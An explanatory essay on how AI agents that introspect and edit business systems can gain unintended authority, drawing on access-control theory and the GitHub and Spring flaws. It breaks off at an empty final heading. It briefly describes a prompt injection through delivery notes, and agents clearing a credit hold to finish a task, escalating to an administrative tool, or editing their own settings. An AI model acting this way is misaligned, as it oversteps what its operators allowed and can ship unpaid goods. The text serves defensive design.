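# The risks of letting AI agents inspect and change the systems they work in

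## What it means for an agent to inspect and change its system

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to act, choosing its own steps towards a goal. A model without tools can only advise. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how such a model suggests a list of steps, which the user carries out one by one, and guesses at whatever it cannot see. An agent can carry out the steps itself, for example by opening a customer's record and editing it.

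Businesses now run agents inside sales systems, databases and code repositories. To work in one of these systems, an agent often has to find out how it is structured, and many systems let the agent look this up while it runs. Some also let the agent change what it finds. Both abilities can give an agent more power than its designers intended, sometimes without the agent breaking any rules.

### What an agent can look up

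In a hypothetical case, a wholesaler keeps its buyers' details in a standard business system and has an agent correct their addresses. The agent's instructions list 12 fields, such as street, postcode and country.

The system's *schema* describes the tables, fields and relations it holds. It records that there is a table of buyers, that each buyer has a postcode and that each order belongs to a buyer, but it doesn't contain the postcodes themselves. A *custom field* is one that the business using the system has added to the standard product. This wholesaler has added a "credit hold" field, which the accounts staff switch on when a buyer falls behind on payments. *Permission metadata* record what each user or program may do, for instance that warehouse staff may read addresses but not prices. *Introspection* is a program's querying of any of this information about the system it runs in. For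 example, the address agent requests the schema of the buyers' table and receives a list of 40 fields.

An agent also has to learn which tools it has. One common way is through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI models to outside programs. In the protocol, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the software that connects the model to it. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tool lists, describes the exchange. The client requests a list of tools from the server, and each entry in the list has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which states what information the tool needs. The sample entry is a weather tool that needs a city name or zip code. The model picks a tool from the list, the client makes the call, and the result goes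 back to the model. The protocol is designed so that a model can "discover and invoke tools automatically", so nobody has to build the tools into the agent beforehand.

A server can show each caller only the tools that the caller's credentials allow, and it can add or remove tools over time. However, the July 2026 version of the specification forbids the server from changing the list of tools as a side effect of the caller's other requests on the same connection. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

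A tool list covers only the outermost layer of a system. Another sample tool in the specification accepts any database query, and most databases accept queries about their own tables, so an agent with such a tool can get from a one-line description to the full schema very quickly. The protocol is also widely used. The Model Context Protocol's release post (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits, though the number of developers must be far smaller because automated build systems download the same kit repeatedly.

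Designers let agents inspect the systems they work in because each customer's system differs. A vendor that sells one agent to thousands of businesses cannot know in advance that one wholesaler has a credit hold field and another business keeps its delivery notes in a custom field. Each business could write a description of its system by hand, but the next change would make it outdated, and an agent relying on it would try to fill in fields that no longer exist. Even tool lists can expire in the Model Context Protocol. The sample list has a lifetime of five minutes, after which the client's stored copy counts as stale.

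A fixed list of 12 fields might be enough for a job as narrow as correcting addresses. Introspection is more useful for broader tasks, which usually come with broader permissions.

### Four powers

An agent's access to a system can include four powers, which an administrator can grant separately: reading data, changing data, reading metadata, and changing metadata. Data are the contents of the system, and metadata are the descriptions and rules around the contents, including the schema and the permission metadata.

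| | Reading | Changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | See a buyer's street | Overwrite the street |
| **Metadata** | Learn that a credit hold field exists, and who may edit it | Add a field, rewrite the rule in a workflow, grant a program new permissions |

Changing metadata differs from the other three powers because metadata determine how much an agent can do with those powers. When an agent asks to read an invoice, the system checks the permission records and allows or refuses the request. An agent that can edit those records can grant itself the access it was refused. It can also grant itself permission to change invoices or to view parts of the schema that an administrator had hidden. The agent may also be able to extend the effects of its actions without editing permissions, by changing a workflow, which is an automatic procedure that runs when something in the system changes. If the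 agent rewrites a workflow's rule, an edit that previously had no further effect may trigger a shipment of goods.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial on how computers control access to stored information, Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user named O'Hara has any way to get at a certain file. Checking O'Hara's own access to the file is not enough. One also has to check whether O'Hara may change the record of who has access, then whether O'Hara may change the record of who may change that record, and so on upwards. Their glossary gives two ways for a system to decide who may alter an authorization. Under hierarchical control, another authorization governs each authorization, and together they form a tree. Under self control, each authorization names the parties who may change it.

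With either design, an administrator who lets an agent change metadata has to follow the chain to its end. A 1976 proof shows that under some sets of rules, no general method can predict where permissions will spread. Some products already let agents make such changes, including Salesforce agents that edit a business's data model.

### Permission and authority

The wholesaler's agent has no such power. It can read the schema and edit buyers' records, because the administrator granted edit rights over the whole record rather than selected fields. The credit hold is one of the 28 fields that the agent's instructions never mentioned. A workflow checks that field before any goods leave the warehouse and releases them only if the hold is off.

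So the agent can release shipments to buyers who have not paid. Someone who reviewed its permissions line by line would find the right to edit a buyer's record but nothing about shipping.

Mark Miller's work on capability security, an approach to how programs should hold rights and pass them on, distinguishes permission from authority. *Paradigm Regained* (2003), by Miller and Shapiro, defines a program's *permission* as what it may do to the things it can reach directly. Its *authority* covers all the effects it can cause, including those it causes through other programs with which the rules let it interact. In the paper's example, a program called Alice may read a password file that another program, Bob, may not, but the rules let Alice talk to Bob, and Alice sends Bob copies of the text. Bob then has authority to read the file without having permission to. That authority depends both on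 how permissions are assigned and on what Alice does with hers. Miller's early definitions were informal, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016), by Drossopoulou, Noble, Miller and colleagues, later proposed formal ones.

At the wholesaler, the workflow is in Alice's position. It has permission to release goods, which the agent lacks, but acts on a field that the agent can write to.

Miller and Shapiro also point out that a map of who can reach what gives only a cautious limit on an agent's authority. If no path runs from the agent to the warehouse, a reviewer can conclude that the agent cannot affect it. If there is a path, the agent may be able to, and the reviewer has to examine how the programs along the path behave to learn more. Here that means opening the workflow and finding the rule about the credit hold. If the workflow only printed the field in a monthly report, the agent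 would have the same permissions but much less authority.

The credit hold seems to be a badly designed field, since anything that controls shipments should have its own lock. The business system files it under data, next to the postcode, and whoever added it was probably thinking of the accounts staff, not a program that reads every field name in the table. The line between data and metadata is less firm than the table above suggests, because a piece of data works like a rule once another program's behavior depends on it.

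### Affordances

Anyone with edit rights over the record could have released those shipments before the agent arrived. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word *affordances* for possibilities of this kind. *The Theory of Affordances* (1979) defines the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, for good or ill. They depend on the animal as much as on the surroundings. For example, a flat, rigid surface at knee height offers a seat, and knee height is lower for a child than for an adult.

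Donald Norman, who brought the term "affordance" into design, explains in *Affordances and Design* that affordances in Gibson's sense need not be visible, known or desirable, and that some are dangerous. Norman's own interest was narrower, because designers mostly care whether the user *perceives* that an action is possible. He regrets not having called this "perceived affordance" from the start. Below, "affordance" has Gibson's wider sense of an action that a system makes possible, whether or not anyone intended it.

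Introspection lets an agent perceive affordances that would otherwise go unnoticed. The wholesaler's clerks use a form that shows the 12 address fields but not the credit hold. The agent finds the credit hold by reading the schema. Norman mentions that designers sometimes leave "back doors" for maintenance staff and would prefer that the average user not know about them. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned against protection that depends on potential attackers' ignorance. Many business systems have probably relied on it for years without trouble, because their users saw forms and had no reason to look further.

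Gibson also says that people level ground and build stairs to change what the environment offers them. An agent that can edit metadata can do something similar to its own surroundings.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

A program can also do harm by using its own authority on someone else's behalf. The standard example, which Hardy calls "nearly true" in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), comes from a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of the company's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, could name a file for its debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write in the directory that held the statistics file. The same directory held the billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the file for debugging output.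 The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy does not blame the code that wrote the output, which was correct until the company granted the compiler the extra licence. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Programming it to reject the billing file by name would not have helped much, because that directory held other sensitive files and could always gain more. The company tried a "switch hats" function that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but soon found programs that needed more than two.

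Hardy's preferred solution is the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a thing and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, the company would give it one for the statistics file, and the compiler could not confuse the two. A name alone grants no such right, so the Model Context Protocol advises servers with logged-in callers to check the caller's authorization every time an agent presents a reference such as a shopping-basket number.

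AI agents fit Hardy's description well. They typically hold standing rights from the business that runs them while working on material from many other people. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article from the security company Semgrep, predicts that agents will multiply confusable deputies "at superhuman rates". Unlike the compiler, agents are also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, which is text that someone places in an agent's input and that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, traces this weakness to "instruction boundary collapse", a failure to keep instructions apart from the content that the agent is only meant to process.

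Suppose a buyer who owes money writes in the delivery notes that the credit hold should be removed. An agent that treats the note as an order will clear the field, and the workflow will ship the goods. The buyer, who had no permission to edit the record, has changed it by using the agent's permission. Even without an attacker, an agent that notices a parcel stuck in the warehouse after an address correction might clear the hold to finish the job.

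### Least privilege

The usual remedy is the principle of *least privilege*, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles. Every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and shortens any later investigation, since fewer programs could have misused the privilege in question.

Miller and Shapiro say it is unclear whether the principle of least privilege means least permission or least authority, and they think the difference is enormous. Their example is copying a file. A user can give a copying program two file names, and the program then needs access to all the user's files to find and open the right ones. Or the user's command interpreter can open the two files itself and pass only those to the program. Both methods produce the same copy, but with the first, the least authority that will do the job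 is all the authority the user has over files.

Under least permission, the address agent could edit the 12 fields and no others. The wholesaler ought to make that change, since the agent could then no longer affect the credit hold, but it might not be enough. Suppose a second workflow reads the country field to decide whether an order needs an export check. The agent must be able to edit the country to correct addresses, so the wholesaler cannot remove that permission, yet a correction can switch an export check on or off. The wholesaler could rewrite the workflow or have a person approve every change of country, but only if somebody there knows that the workflow reads the field.

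## The 1976 proof that spreading permissions cannot always be predicted

Before granting a permission, an administrator may want to know who else could end up with it. If nobody can pass permissions on, the permission records contain the answer. But if users and programs can grant permissions to one another, or create new users who can do the same, the answer depends on everything they might do later. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) presents a simple model of such systems and proves that no algorithm can answer the question for all of them.

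### The access matrix

The model is a table, the *access matrix*, with a row for each subject and a column for each object. A *subject* is something that can act, such as a running program, and an *object* is something a subject can have rights over, such as a file. Subjects are also objects, so each subject has both a row and a column. Each cell lists the rights one subject has over one object.

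*Commands* change the matrix. A command first tests whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they all do, it carries out a fixed series of operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. A command can't loop or test whether a right is missing. In one example from the paper, a program named Sam creates two files and becomes their owner. Sam then uses its ownership to let another program, Joe, run one and read the other.

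An even smaller system shows how rights spread. It has three subjects, A, B and C, each of which can read one file.

| | A | B | C | File 1 | File 2 | File 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | | | read | | |
| **B** | | | | | read | |
| **C** | | | | | | read |

Suppose the system has two commands. The first lets a subject that can read a file give another subject the right to read it. The second lets a subject give another subject the right to grant. Both work only for a subject that has "grant" in its own cell, where its row and column meet. At first no subject has "grant" there, so neither command can run, and the three rights in the table are the only reachable ones.

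Then an administrator enters "grant" in A's own cell. A can now let B and C read File 1, which would bring the total to five read rights. A can also give B and C the right to grant. If B then shares File 2 and C shares File 3, every subject can read every file.

| | Read rights reachable | Grant rights reachable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can grant | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A can grant reading only | 5 | 1 | 6 |
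| A can also grant the right to grant | 9 | 3 | 12 |

The administrator added one right, and the number of reachable rights rose by nine. Without the command for passing on the right to grant, it would have risen by only three. These totals cover what could happen, but B and C might never share their files.

### The safety question

Harrison and colleagues ask whether any sequence of commands from a given starting matrix can enter a particular right into a cell that did not contain it before. If so, the system is *unsafe* for that right. The three-subject system becomes unsafe for reading once A can grant.

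A system that is "unsafe" in this sense is not necessarily bad, since people use most systems partly to share things. If a file's owner can give others access to it, almost any system is unsafe for that access. The paper suggests deleting trusted subjects from the matrix first to get a more useful answer, so that only leaks through other subjects count.

*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, points out that the word "before" is ambiguous. It could mean at the start or immediately before the command. Under the 1976 paper's formal definition, a system is unsafe if a subject can lose a right and later get it back. Tripunitara and Li think Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman probably meant "at the start", which also seems closer to what an administrator would want to know. No general algorithm can decide safety under either reading.

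### Why no algorithm can answer it in general

For the three-subject system, one can apply the commands until nothing changes. The matrix has 18 cells and there are two kinds of right, so it can hold at most 36 entries. This works only because neither command creates anything. If commands can create subjects, the matrix can keep growing. A program that tries every sequence of commands will eventually find a leak if there is one, but if there is none, it may run forever without establishing that the system is safe.

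Harrison and colleagues show that even a cleverer program could not always avoid the endless search. Their proof uses an access matrix to imitate any *Turing machine*, a very simple idealized computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits at one cell. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine which symbol the machine writes, whether the head moves left or right, and which state comes next. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

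The proof translates the machine into a matrix as follows.

| Turing machine | Access matrix |
|---|---|
| A cell of the tape | A subject |
| The order of the cells | Each subject has the right "own" over the next one |
| The symbol in a cell | A right that the subject has over itself |
| The machine's state and the head's position | One more right, which the subject at the head's position has over itself |
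| A step of the machine | A command |
| Reaching the final state | The right for the final state enters the matrix |

Suppose the head is at the second cell, the symbol there is X and the machine is in state q. The second subject then has the rights X and q over itself. If the machine's next step is to write Y, move left and enter state p, the matching command checks that the first subject owns the second and that the second has X and q over itself. It then replaces X and q with Y in the second subject's rights over itself, and adds p to the first subject's rights over itself. If the head moves right past the last cell used so far, the command also creates a new subject to extend the tape.

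Only one state right is in the matrix at a time, so at most one command can run, and the matrix has to follow the machine step by step. The right for the final state enters the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always answer the safety question could also determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do. The safety question is therefore *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

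Tripunitara and Li found two errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper and a small gap in this proof, which does not cover machines that start in their final state. Checking for that case first closes the gap, so the theorem still holds.

Harrison and colleagues also prove the stronger result that, for some fixed set of commands, no algorithm can answer the question for every starting matrix. Writing a separate algorithm for each system would therefore not always work either. It may still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe. The paper compares the problem to ambiguity in the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but most programming languages have grammars of a kind that a program can test.

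### Systems whose safety an algorithm can decide

Designers can restrict a system's commands so that it cannot imitate a Turing machine and an algorithm can answer the safety question. The 1976 paper and later work establish which restrictions are enough, and Purdue University's lecture notes, *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, summarize these results.

| Restriction | Can an algorithm always decide safety? |
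|---|---|
| None | No |
| Each command performs one operation | Yes |
| No command creates anything | Yes, but possibly very slowly |
| No command deletes or destroys anything, and each tests up to two cells | No |
| No command deletes or destroys anything, and each tests one cell | Yes |

With one operation per command, no command can create a subject and give it a right in the same step. New subjects all start out blank, so creating more than one of them doesn't help a right to spread. This limits how long the shortest route to a leak can be. With *g* kinds of right, *s* subjects and *o* objects at the start, the paper's limit on the number of commands leading up to the leak is

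*g* × (*s* + 1) × (*o* + 1) + 1.

The three-subject system satisfies this restriction. It has two kinds of right, three subjects and six objects, so the limit is 2 × 4 × 7 + 1 = 57 commands. One of the errors Tripunitara and Li found is that the argument for this limit ignores cases where a subject loses a right and regains it. Their corrected proof allows somewhat longer sequences of commands, and safety remains decidable.

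Harrison and colleagues themselves call such systems "not terribly realistic". Even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations.

A ban on creation offers only limited help. Every real computer has limited storage, so in principle an algorithm can always decide whether a real system is safe by checking every state the system could reach. But the number of states can be enormous, and the paper shows that without creation the question is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The known methods for such problems can take exponential time, so an administrator may be unable in practice to determine whether even a finite system is safe.

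Surprisingly, a system that only adds rights and never deletes them can still be undecidable if its commands test two cells. Ordinary rules often need two tests. For example, "an owner who can read a file may let others read it" tests for ownership and for the right to read.

### The take-grant model

The *take-grant model* fixes the commands in advance. Researchers developed it in response to the 1976 theorem, according to Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*. The model represents a system as a network of subjects and objects, with arrows that show who has which rights over what. Four rules change the network:

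- **Take:** a subject with the take right over something can copy any right which that thing has.
- **Grant:** a subject with the grant right over something can give it any right that the subject has.
- **Create:** a subject can create a new subject or object, with any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up rights that it has.

In 1977 Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder published a linear-time test for this model, so a network twice as large takes about twice as long to check. In a network made up only of subjects, one subject can get a right if another has it and a chain of take and grant arrows connects the two.

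Rights can travel in either direction along an arrow. Suppose A has the grant right over B, which lets A give its own rights to B, and B can read a file that A cannot. Snyder shows how A can obtain B's right to read the file. A creates a new object over which it has both take and grant rights, and gives B the right to grant to that object. B then gives the object the right to read the file, and A takes that right from the object. An administrator who treated the arrow from A to B as one-way would miss this route.

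The take-grant model allows unlimited creation, as the 1976 model does, but here creation makes it much less difficult to predict how rights spread. Frank and Bishop (1996), in *Extending The Take-Grant Protection System*, explain that each subject needs to create only one new object, because it can have every right over that object and a second would add nothing. To find all reachable rights, one can let each subject create one object and then apply the take and grant rules until nothing changes. In the worst case, the time this takes grows with the fourth power of the number of subjects and objects, which is much slower than checking a single right.

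Lipton and Snyder's test assumes that everyone cooperates. In the example above, B has to put its own right into the new object. Snyder also analyzes theft, in which no original holder of the right grants it to anyone, and calculates how many subjects must take part in a transfer. In an example from UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026), moving a read right across a network takes five steps and requires four subjects to act. If those subjects are people, one of them may well refuse. AI agents may be easier to persuade, for instance through prompt injection.

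### Policy languages that software can analyze

Modern systems often decide access by *policies*, written rules about who may do what. Policy languages such as Amazon's Cedar limit what a policy can express so that software can answer questions about a whole set of policies, for instance whether any of them lets a contractor read payroll files. Limiting the language is the practical response to the 1976 theorem, and it seems a good one for a fixed set of policies.

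But if an agent can edit the policies, an analysis of the current ones does not show what will be allowed after an edit. The administrator would also have to restrict the edits, for example by letting the agent choose from a short list of approved policies, or by having the software analyze each proposed change before it takes effect. Without such limits, the system as a whole may not be analyzable even if the policy language is.

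Policies can also depend on data. UC Davis describes a version of the access matrix in which commands can test and update attributes of subjects. In its example, a file's owner may let someone else read it only if the owner's job code is between 3 and 5. An agent that can edit job codes could therefore change who can grant access, even without any right to edit permissions. Like the wholesaler's credit hold, which controlled shipments, the job code looks like ordinary data but affects access.

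### Mandatory access control for agents

Under *mandatory access control*, a central policy limits what programs may do, even if their users want to allow more. In January 2026, Ji, Wu and colleagues proposed SEAgent, a version for AI agents, in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*.

One attack they want to stop is a confused deputy. In their demonstration, a user installs a search agent from an outside source. The search agent has no access to the front door, but it sends a message asking a smart lock agent to open it, and the lock agent does. In an access matrix, the search agent would never have any right over the lock.

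SEAgent labels each tool according to what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is trustworthy or private. Agents and databases get simpler labels. While the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph of the information flowing between them, their tools and their databases. Before each tool call, it checks the graph against its policies, starting with the most specific. It applies the first policy that matches, which allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. One policy blocks a tool from making sensitive changes if unvetted information from an outside source has flowed into the process. Ji and colleagues report that no attack in their benchmark tests succeeded against SEAgent.

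SEAgent avoids the safety question by checking each flow of information as it happens, so it doesn't have to predict where access might spread. This is a sensible way around the theorem, but the protection depends on the policies. If no policy matches a call, SEAgent allows it, so a route that nobody anticipated stays open. When SEAgent asks about a blocked action, the user can also choose to always allow that pattern, which adds a permanent exception for that exact flow of information. A user who wants to finish the job has an obvious reason to choose this, and the exceptions can accumulate.

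Ji and colleagues also assume that agents exceed their privileges only when an attacker prompts them to, which seems too optimistic. In one case from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), an agent enrolling a student met a temporary service error and switched to an administrative tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

### Escalation by authorized steps

An agent can also exceed its intended role without gaining any permission or exploiting a software flaw. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines *semantic privilege escalation* as a sequence of tool calls that are each authorized but whose combined effect goes beyond what anyone intended to authorize.

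Suppose the wholesaler has an agent that may read buyers' payment histories, write reports and share reports with the delivery company. To explain a late parcel, the agent reads a buyer's payment history, copies it into a report and shares the report with the company. A program that checks calls one at a time approves all three calls, because the agent has permission for each and the check on the last one doesn't cover where the report's contents came from.

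Answering the 1976 safety question would not help either, because no right enters a new cell. The problem is the agent's authority, not its permissions, which stay the same throughout.

Researchers extended the take-grant model in 1979 to cover part of this problem. Frank and Bishop describe the added rules, which track where information can flow when nobody's rights change. For instance, if one program can write to a file and another can read it, information can pass from the first to the second. For the wholesaler, this analysis could show in advance that payment histories can reach the delivery company. It would also produce many warnings about harmless flows, because any agent that can read records and write reports could in principle copy the records into the reports. It would not cover effects such as a workflow that ships goods when a field changes.

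SEAgent looks at actual flows, so it should produce fewer false warnings. One of its policies blocks an agent from sending an email after a tool returns highly sensitive personal data, and a similar policy could stop the agent from sharing the report. But SEAgent clears its graph at the end of each round of work and restores only the connections behind what the agent recalls from memory. If the agent saved the report on Monday and shared it during another task on Friday, the policy might work only if the tool that opened the report had a "personal" label.

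Any such check also needs a standard for what counts as too much. Chu's definition refers to the intended scope of the authorization. Ji and colleagues define escalation as any action outside the smallest set needed for the user's request, and acknowledge that this set is often unknown in advance. The wholesaler may want the delivery company to see a buyer's phone number but not the buyer's debts. Unless someone has written down that limit, a program examining the whole sequence has nothing to compare it with.

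## Reflection flaws at GitHub in 2012 and in Spring in 2022

Someone who writes down a limit for a program can list what it may touch, or list what it may not touch and leave the rest open. Both lists can have the same effect as long as the system doesn't change. Two flaws in software for building websites show what can happen when developers use neither list, and when they don't update a list of forbidden names as the system changes.

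### Reflection and unsafe reflection

*Reflection* is a programming feature that lets software inspect and alter its own structure while running. Suppose a website has a form for changing a postcode and a phone number. Without reflection, the programmer writes one instruction to copy the postcode into the customer's record and another to copy the phone number. With reflection, a general routine takes each value that arrives, looks in the record for a field with the same name and fills it in. The same routine also works for fields that someone adds later.

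This saves a lot of work. On dhh.dk, David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, calls handling every form field twice "inefficient at best and error prone at worst". (A framework is ready-made code on which developers build their own applications.)

However, whoever sends the names now decides which parts of the program the routine acts on. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, uses the term *unsafe reflection* for programs that let outside input select which code to use without properly restricting the choice. For example, a website might let users name a type of chart and then run the code with that name. A user who names different code may get past a login or permission check. GCVE's *CWE-470*, a page in a public database of vulnerabilities, lists 216 flaws of this kind, the newest from September 2026. A "reflection attack"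 is an unrelated trick against login protocols, in which an attacker sends a system's own challenge back to it to get the right answer.

The GitHub and Spring flaws belong to different but related categories. GitHub's flaw was *mass assignment*, the name MITRE's *CWE-915* uses when software accepts values for several fields at once without controlling which ones the sender may change. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE classifies the Spring flaw as code injection in its *CVE-2022-22965* (2022). In both cases, though, the software used names from a web request to find and alter parts of itself.

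### GitHub, March 2012

GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, was built with Rails and hosted the Rails project's own code. At the time, a Rails application that copied a form into a record would accept a new value for any field, including fields that the form did not show. *GitHub incidents spawns Rails security debate* (Willis, 2012) reports that Rails came with lists of allowed and forbidden fields, but neither was on by default. The problem was well known. A 2008 article had pointed out that four of the five most popular Rails applications were vulnerable.

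On March 1, 2012, GitHub user Egor Homakov asked the Rails developers how the framework could make people protect their sites. The next day he used the flaw on GitHub to date a bug report to the year 3012. Xavier Noria, a Rails developer, replied that the team already knew about the issue and liked how Rails worked, and that developers were responsible for securing their own applications.

On March 4, Homakov submitted the form where users update their public keys, which GitHub uses to recognize who is uploading code. He set a field that the form did not offer and so attached his own key to the Rails project's account. This let him change the project's code, and he added one harmless file that drew attention to the flaw.

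GitHub's *Public Key Security Vulnerability and Mitigation* puts the attack at 8:49 a.m. and the fix at 9:53. GitHub deleted the key, suspended Homakov and began checking all its code for similar mistakes. It found that he had compromised three accounts, two of them apparently as tests. Later that day, GitHub's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2012) announced that the company had restored his account because it had found no malicious intent. INCIBE's *CVE-2012-2055* rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10.

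Developers then argued about whether GitHub or Rails was to blame. GitHub had fixed its site in about an hour without any change to Rails, which supports Noria's view that developers already had the tools they needed. But GitHub's staff were among the most experienced Rails developers in the world, and they had still missed the problem. This seems the stronger argument, because the default applies on every site whose developers forget to change it. As Willis notes, users of the programming language PHP had been through the same dispute. PHP used to let form input set a program's variables by default, and its developers eventually removed the feature.

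The Rails developers soon changed their default too. In late March, spastorino (2012), in *[ANN] Rails 3.2.3 has been released!*, announced that newly created applications would accept only the fields on an allowed list. Existing applications kept the old behavior so that the upgrade would not break them. This left the sites most likely to have the flaw unprotected until their developers acted.

In *Strong parameters* (dhh, 2012), Heinemeier Hansson proposed that the next major version move the list out of the description of the record and into the code that handles requests. A developer can then permit different fields for different users, so that a clerk may edit a field that a customer may not. A developer who forgets the list gets an error message, and the application doesn't save the form.

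### Spring, March 2022

Spring, a framework for Java applications, also copies values from web requests into a program's objects, which are bundles of data and code, by matching names. By default, a request can set every public property of an object and of any objects attached to it. For example, a request can set the city in a customer's address even if the address is a separate object.

In Java, every object is linked to a description of its class, the kind of object it is. Through that description, a request could once reach the *class loader*, the part of Java that finds and loads a program's code. Spring's developers closed that route in 2010 by blocking particular property names. Java 9, released in 2017, gave classes a new property that led to the same class loader. Spring did not block the new property's name, so the 2010 protection failed even though no one had changed it. *Spring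 Core on JDK9+ is vulnerable to remote code execution* (2022), from the security company Praetorian, describes the resulting flaw as a bypass of the 2010 fix. The route was apparently open for more than four years before the flaw became public.

According to *Spring Framework RCE, Early Announcement* (Stoyanchev, 2022), VMware, the software company that ran the Spring project, received a report of the flaw late on a Tuesday night. Full details leaked on Wednesday, and repaired versions came out on Thursday. Dormann, writing for the CERT Coordination Center, a US security organization, warns that an attacker might be able to run any code with the application's privileges, in some cases without logging in. INCIBE rates the flaw as critical, with a score of 9.8 out of 10. By April 4 it was on the US government's list of flaws that attackers have exploited, according to GCVE.

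The flaw affected Spring Framework 5.3 before version 5.3.18, 5.2 before version 5.2.20, and all older releases, if they ran on Java 9 or later. The reported attack also required an older way of installing applications. Spring Boot, a toolkit for building Spring applications, does not use that method by default, but Stoyanchev warns that other attacks might be possible. The main remedy was to upgrade Spring. Stopgaps for those who could not upgrade included returning to Java 8, which lacks the new property, and adding to the list of forbidden names.

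Two weeks later, Brannen (2022), in *Spring Framework Data Binding Rules Vulnerability (CVE-2022-22968)*, explained that each forbidden name on that list blocked only the exact capitalization the developer had typed. Spring's developers made the check ignore capitalization, but they had to repair it again in 2024 because the rules for converting capitals to small letters differ between languages. Spring's *CVE-2025-22233* (2025) reported that requests could still get past the list in some cases, though it rated the problem as low in severity.

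Spring's current documentation, *Data Binding*, advises developers to stop using forbidden lists from version 7.1 on. It calls them "fragile" and notes that they easily fall out of step with the actual properties. It recommends objects that contain only the expected fields, or else an allowed list. Spring's *DataBinder*, the documentation for the much older version 4.2, already urged developers to list the allowed fields. But developers who let requests fill in ordinary database records still have to remember to do so.

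### Forbidden lists and allowed lists

The wholesaler's buyer records have 40 fields, and the address agent needs 12 of them. The wholesaler could forbid the other 28 or allow only the 12, and at first the effect is the same. But if someone then adds a field for each buyer's discount, the agent can edit it under the forbidden list and not under the allowed list.

An allowed list can also go out of date. If the wholesaler adds a field for apartment numbers, the agent cannot fill it in until someone updates the list. But somebody will probably notice quickly, because addresses will be incomplete. Nobody has the same reason to notice that the agent could change discounts. Saltzer and Schroeder made this argument for "fail-safe defaults" in 1975. They argued that a mistake in a system that grants access explicitly tends to cause a refusal, which people soon detect, while a mistake in a system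 that excludes access tends to let someone in, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

Allowed lists also make a system easier to review. Hearth points out in *Strong Parameters As Documentation* that the list in Rails documents what data the application uses to create a record. With only a forbidden list, a reviewer must also look up every field in the record to see which ones remain open.

Still, forbidden lists are sometimes hard to avoid. MITRE recommends allowed lists where possible, yet one of its examples relies on a short forbidden list. The code in that example can set a value anywhere in any object. The programmer who writes it cannot know which fields other programmers will need, but does know a few names that lead into the language's internals. Forbidding those names is a reasonable compromise for general-purpose code, but like Spring's 2010 fix, the list will miss any such name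 the language adds later.

Allowed lists can fail too. The software company makandra describes a 2014 flaw in which some ways of creating a record in Rails skipped the allowed list, so a request could again set every field. Wildcards can also let in new fields. The sample list in Spring's documentation permits every field whose name ends in "Address", including any added later. An allowed list is only safe against new features if it names each item and the system checks it on every route.

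### How far the lesson applies to agents

Mass assignment has already occurred in AI software. MITRE lists a case in which an application for using language models let requests change a sensitive variable. An agent's instructions often do the same job as GitHub's form, which showed users the fields that the designers had in mind, although the server accepted others. The wholesaler's instructions mention 12 fields, but the business system accepts edits to all 40. To limit the agent, the wholesaler has to put the list of allowed fields in the business system, which can then reject an edit to the credit hold whether it results from a prompt injection or from the agent trying to be helpful.

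Homakov knew about mass assignment and went looking for it. Finding the Spring flaw required detailed knowledge of Java, and an ordinary customer filling in a form would almost certainly never have come across it. An agent, however, can come across an opening like the credit hold during ordinary work, just by reading the schema. A gap in a forbidden list could therefore start to matter within days, rather than years, of someone adding a field.

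Such an edit may also be harder to spot afterwards. A stranger's key on the Rails project's account was clearly wrong once someone saw it, but when an agent changes a field it has permission to change, the log shows an authorized program doing what looks like its usual work.

Lists of allowed fields work best for agents with narrow tasks. A web form has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the fields in advance. A vendor that doesn't know its customers' custom fields may be tempted to allow everything except a few dangerous ones. Each business could instead approve new fields as the agent asks for them. This would interrupt staff more often, and they might start approving requests without reading them, but a field that nobody had considered would stay blocked.

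An allowed list of tools restricts an agent very little if one of the tools accepts any database query. It also gives little protection if the agent can edit it, as some coding assistants could with their own settings. Even the wholesaler's 12 address fields include the country, which may control an export check. An allowed list keeps new names from becoming available to the agent, but somebody still has to check what the listed names do whenever another program starts using them.

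## Configuration drift at Knight Capital in 2012 and Cloudflare in 2025

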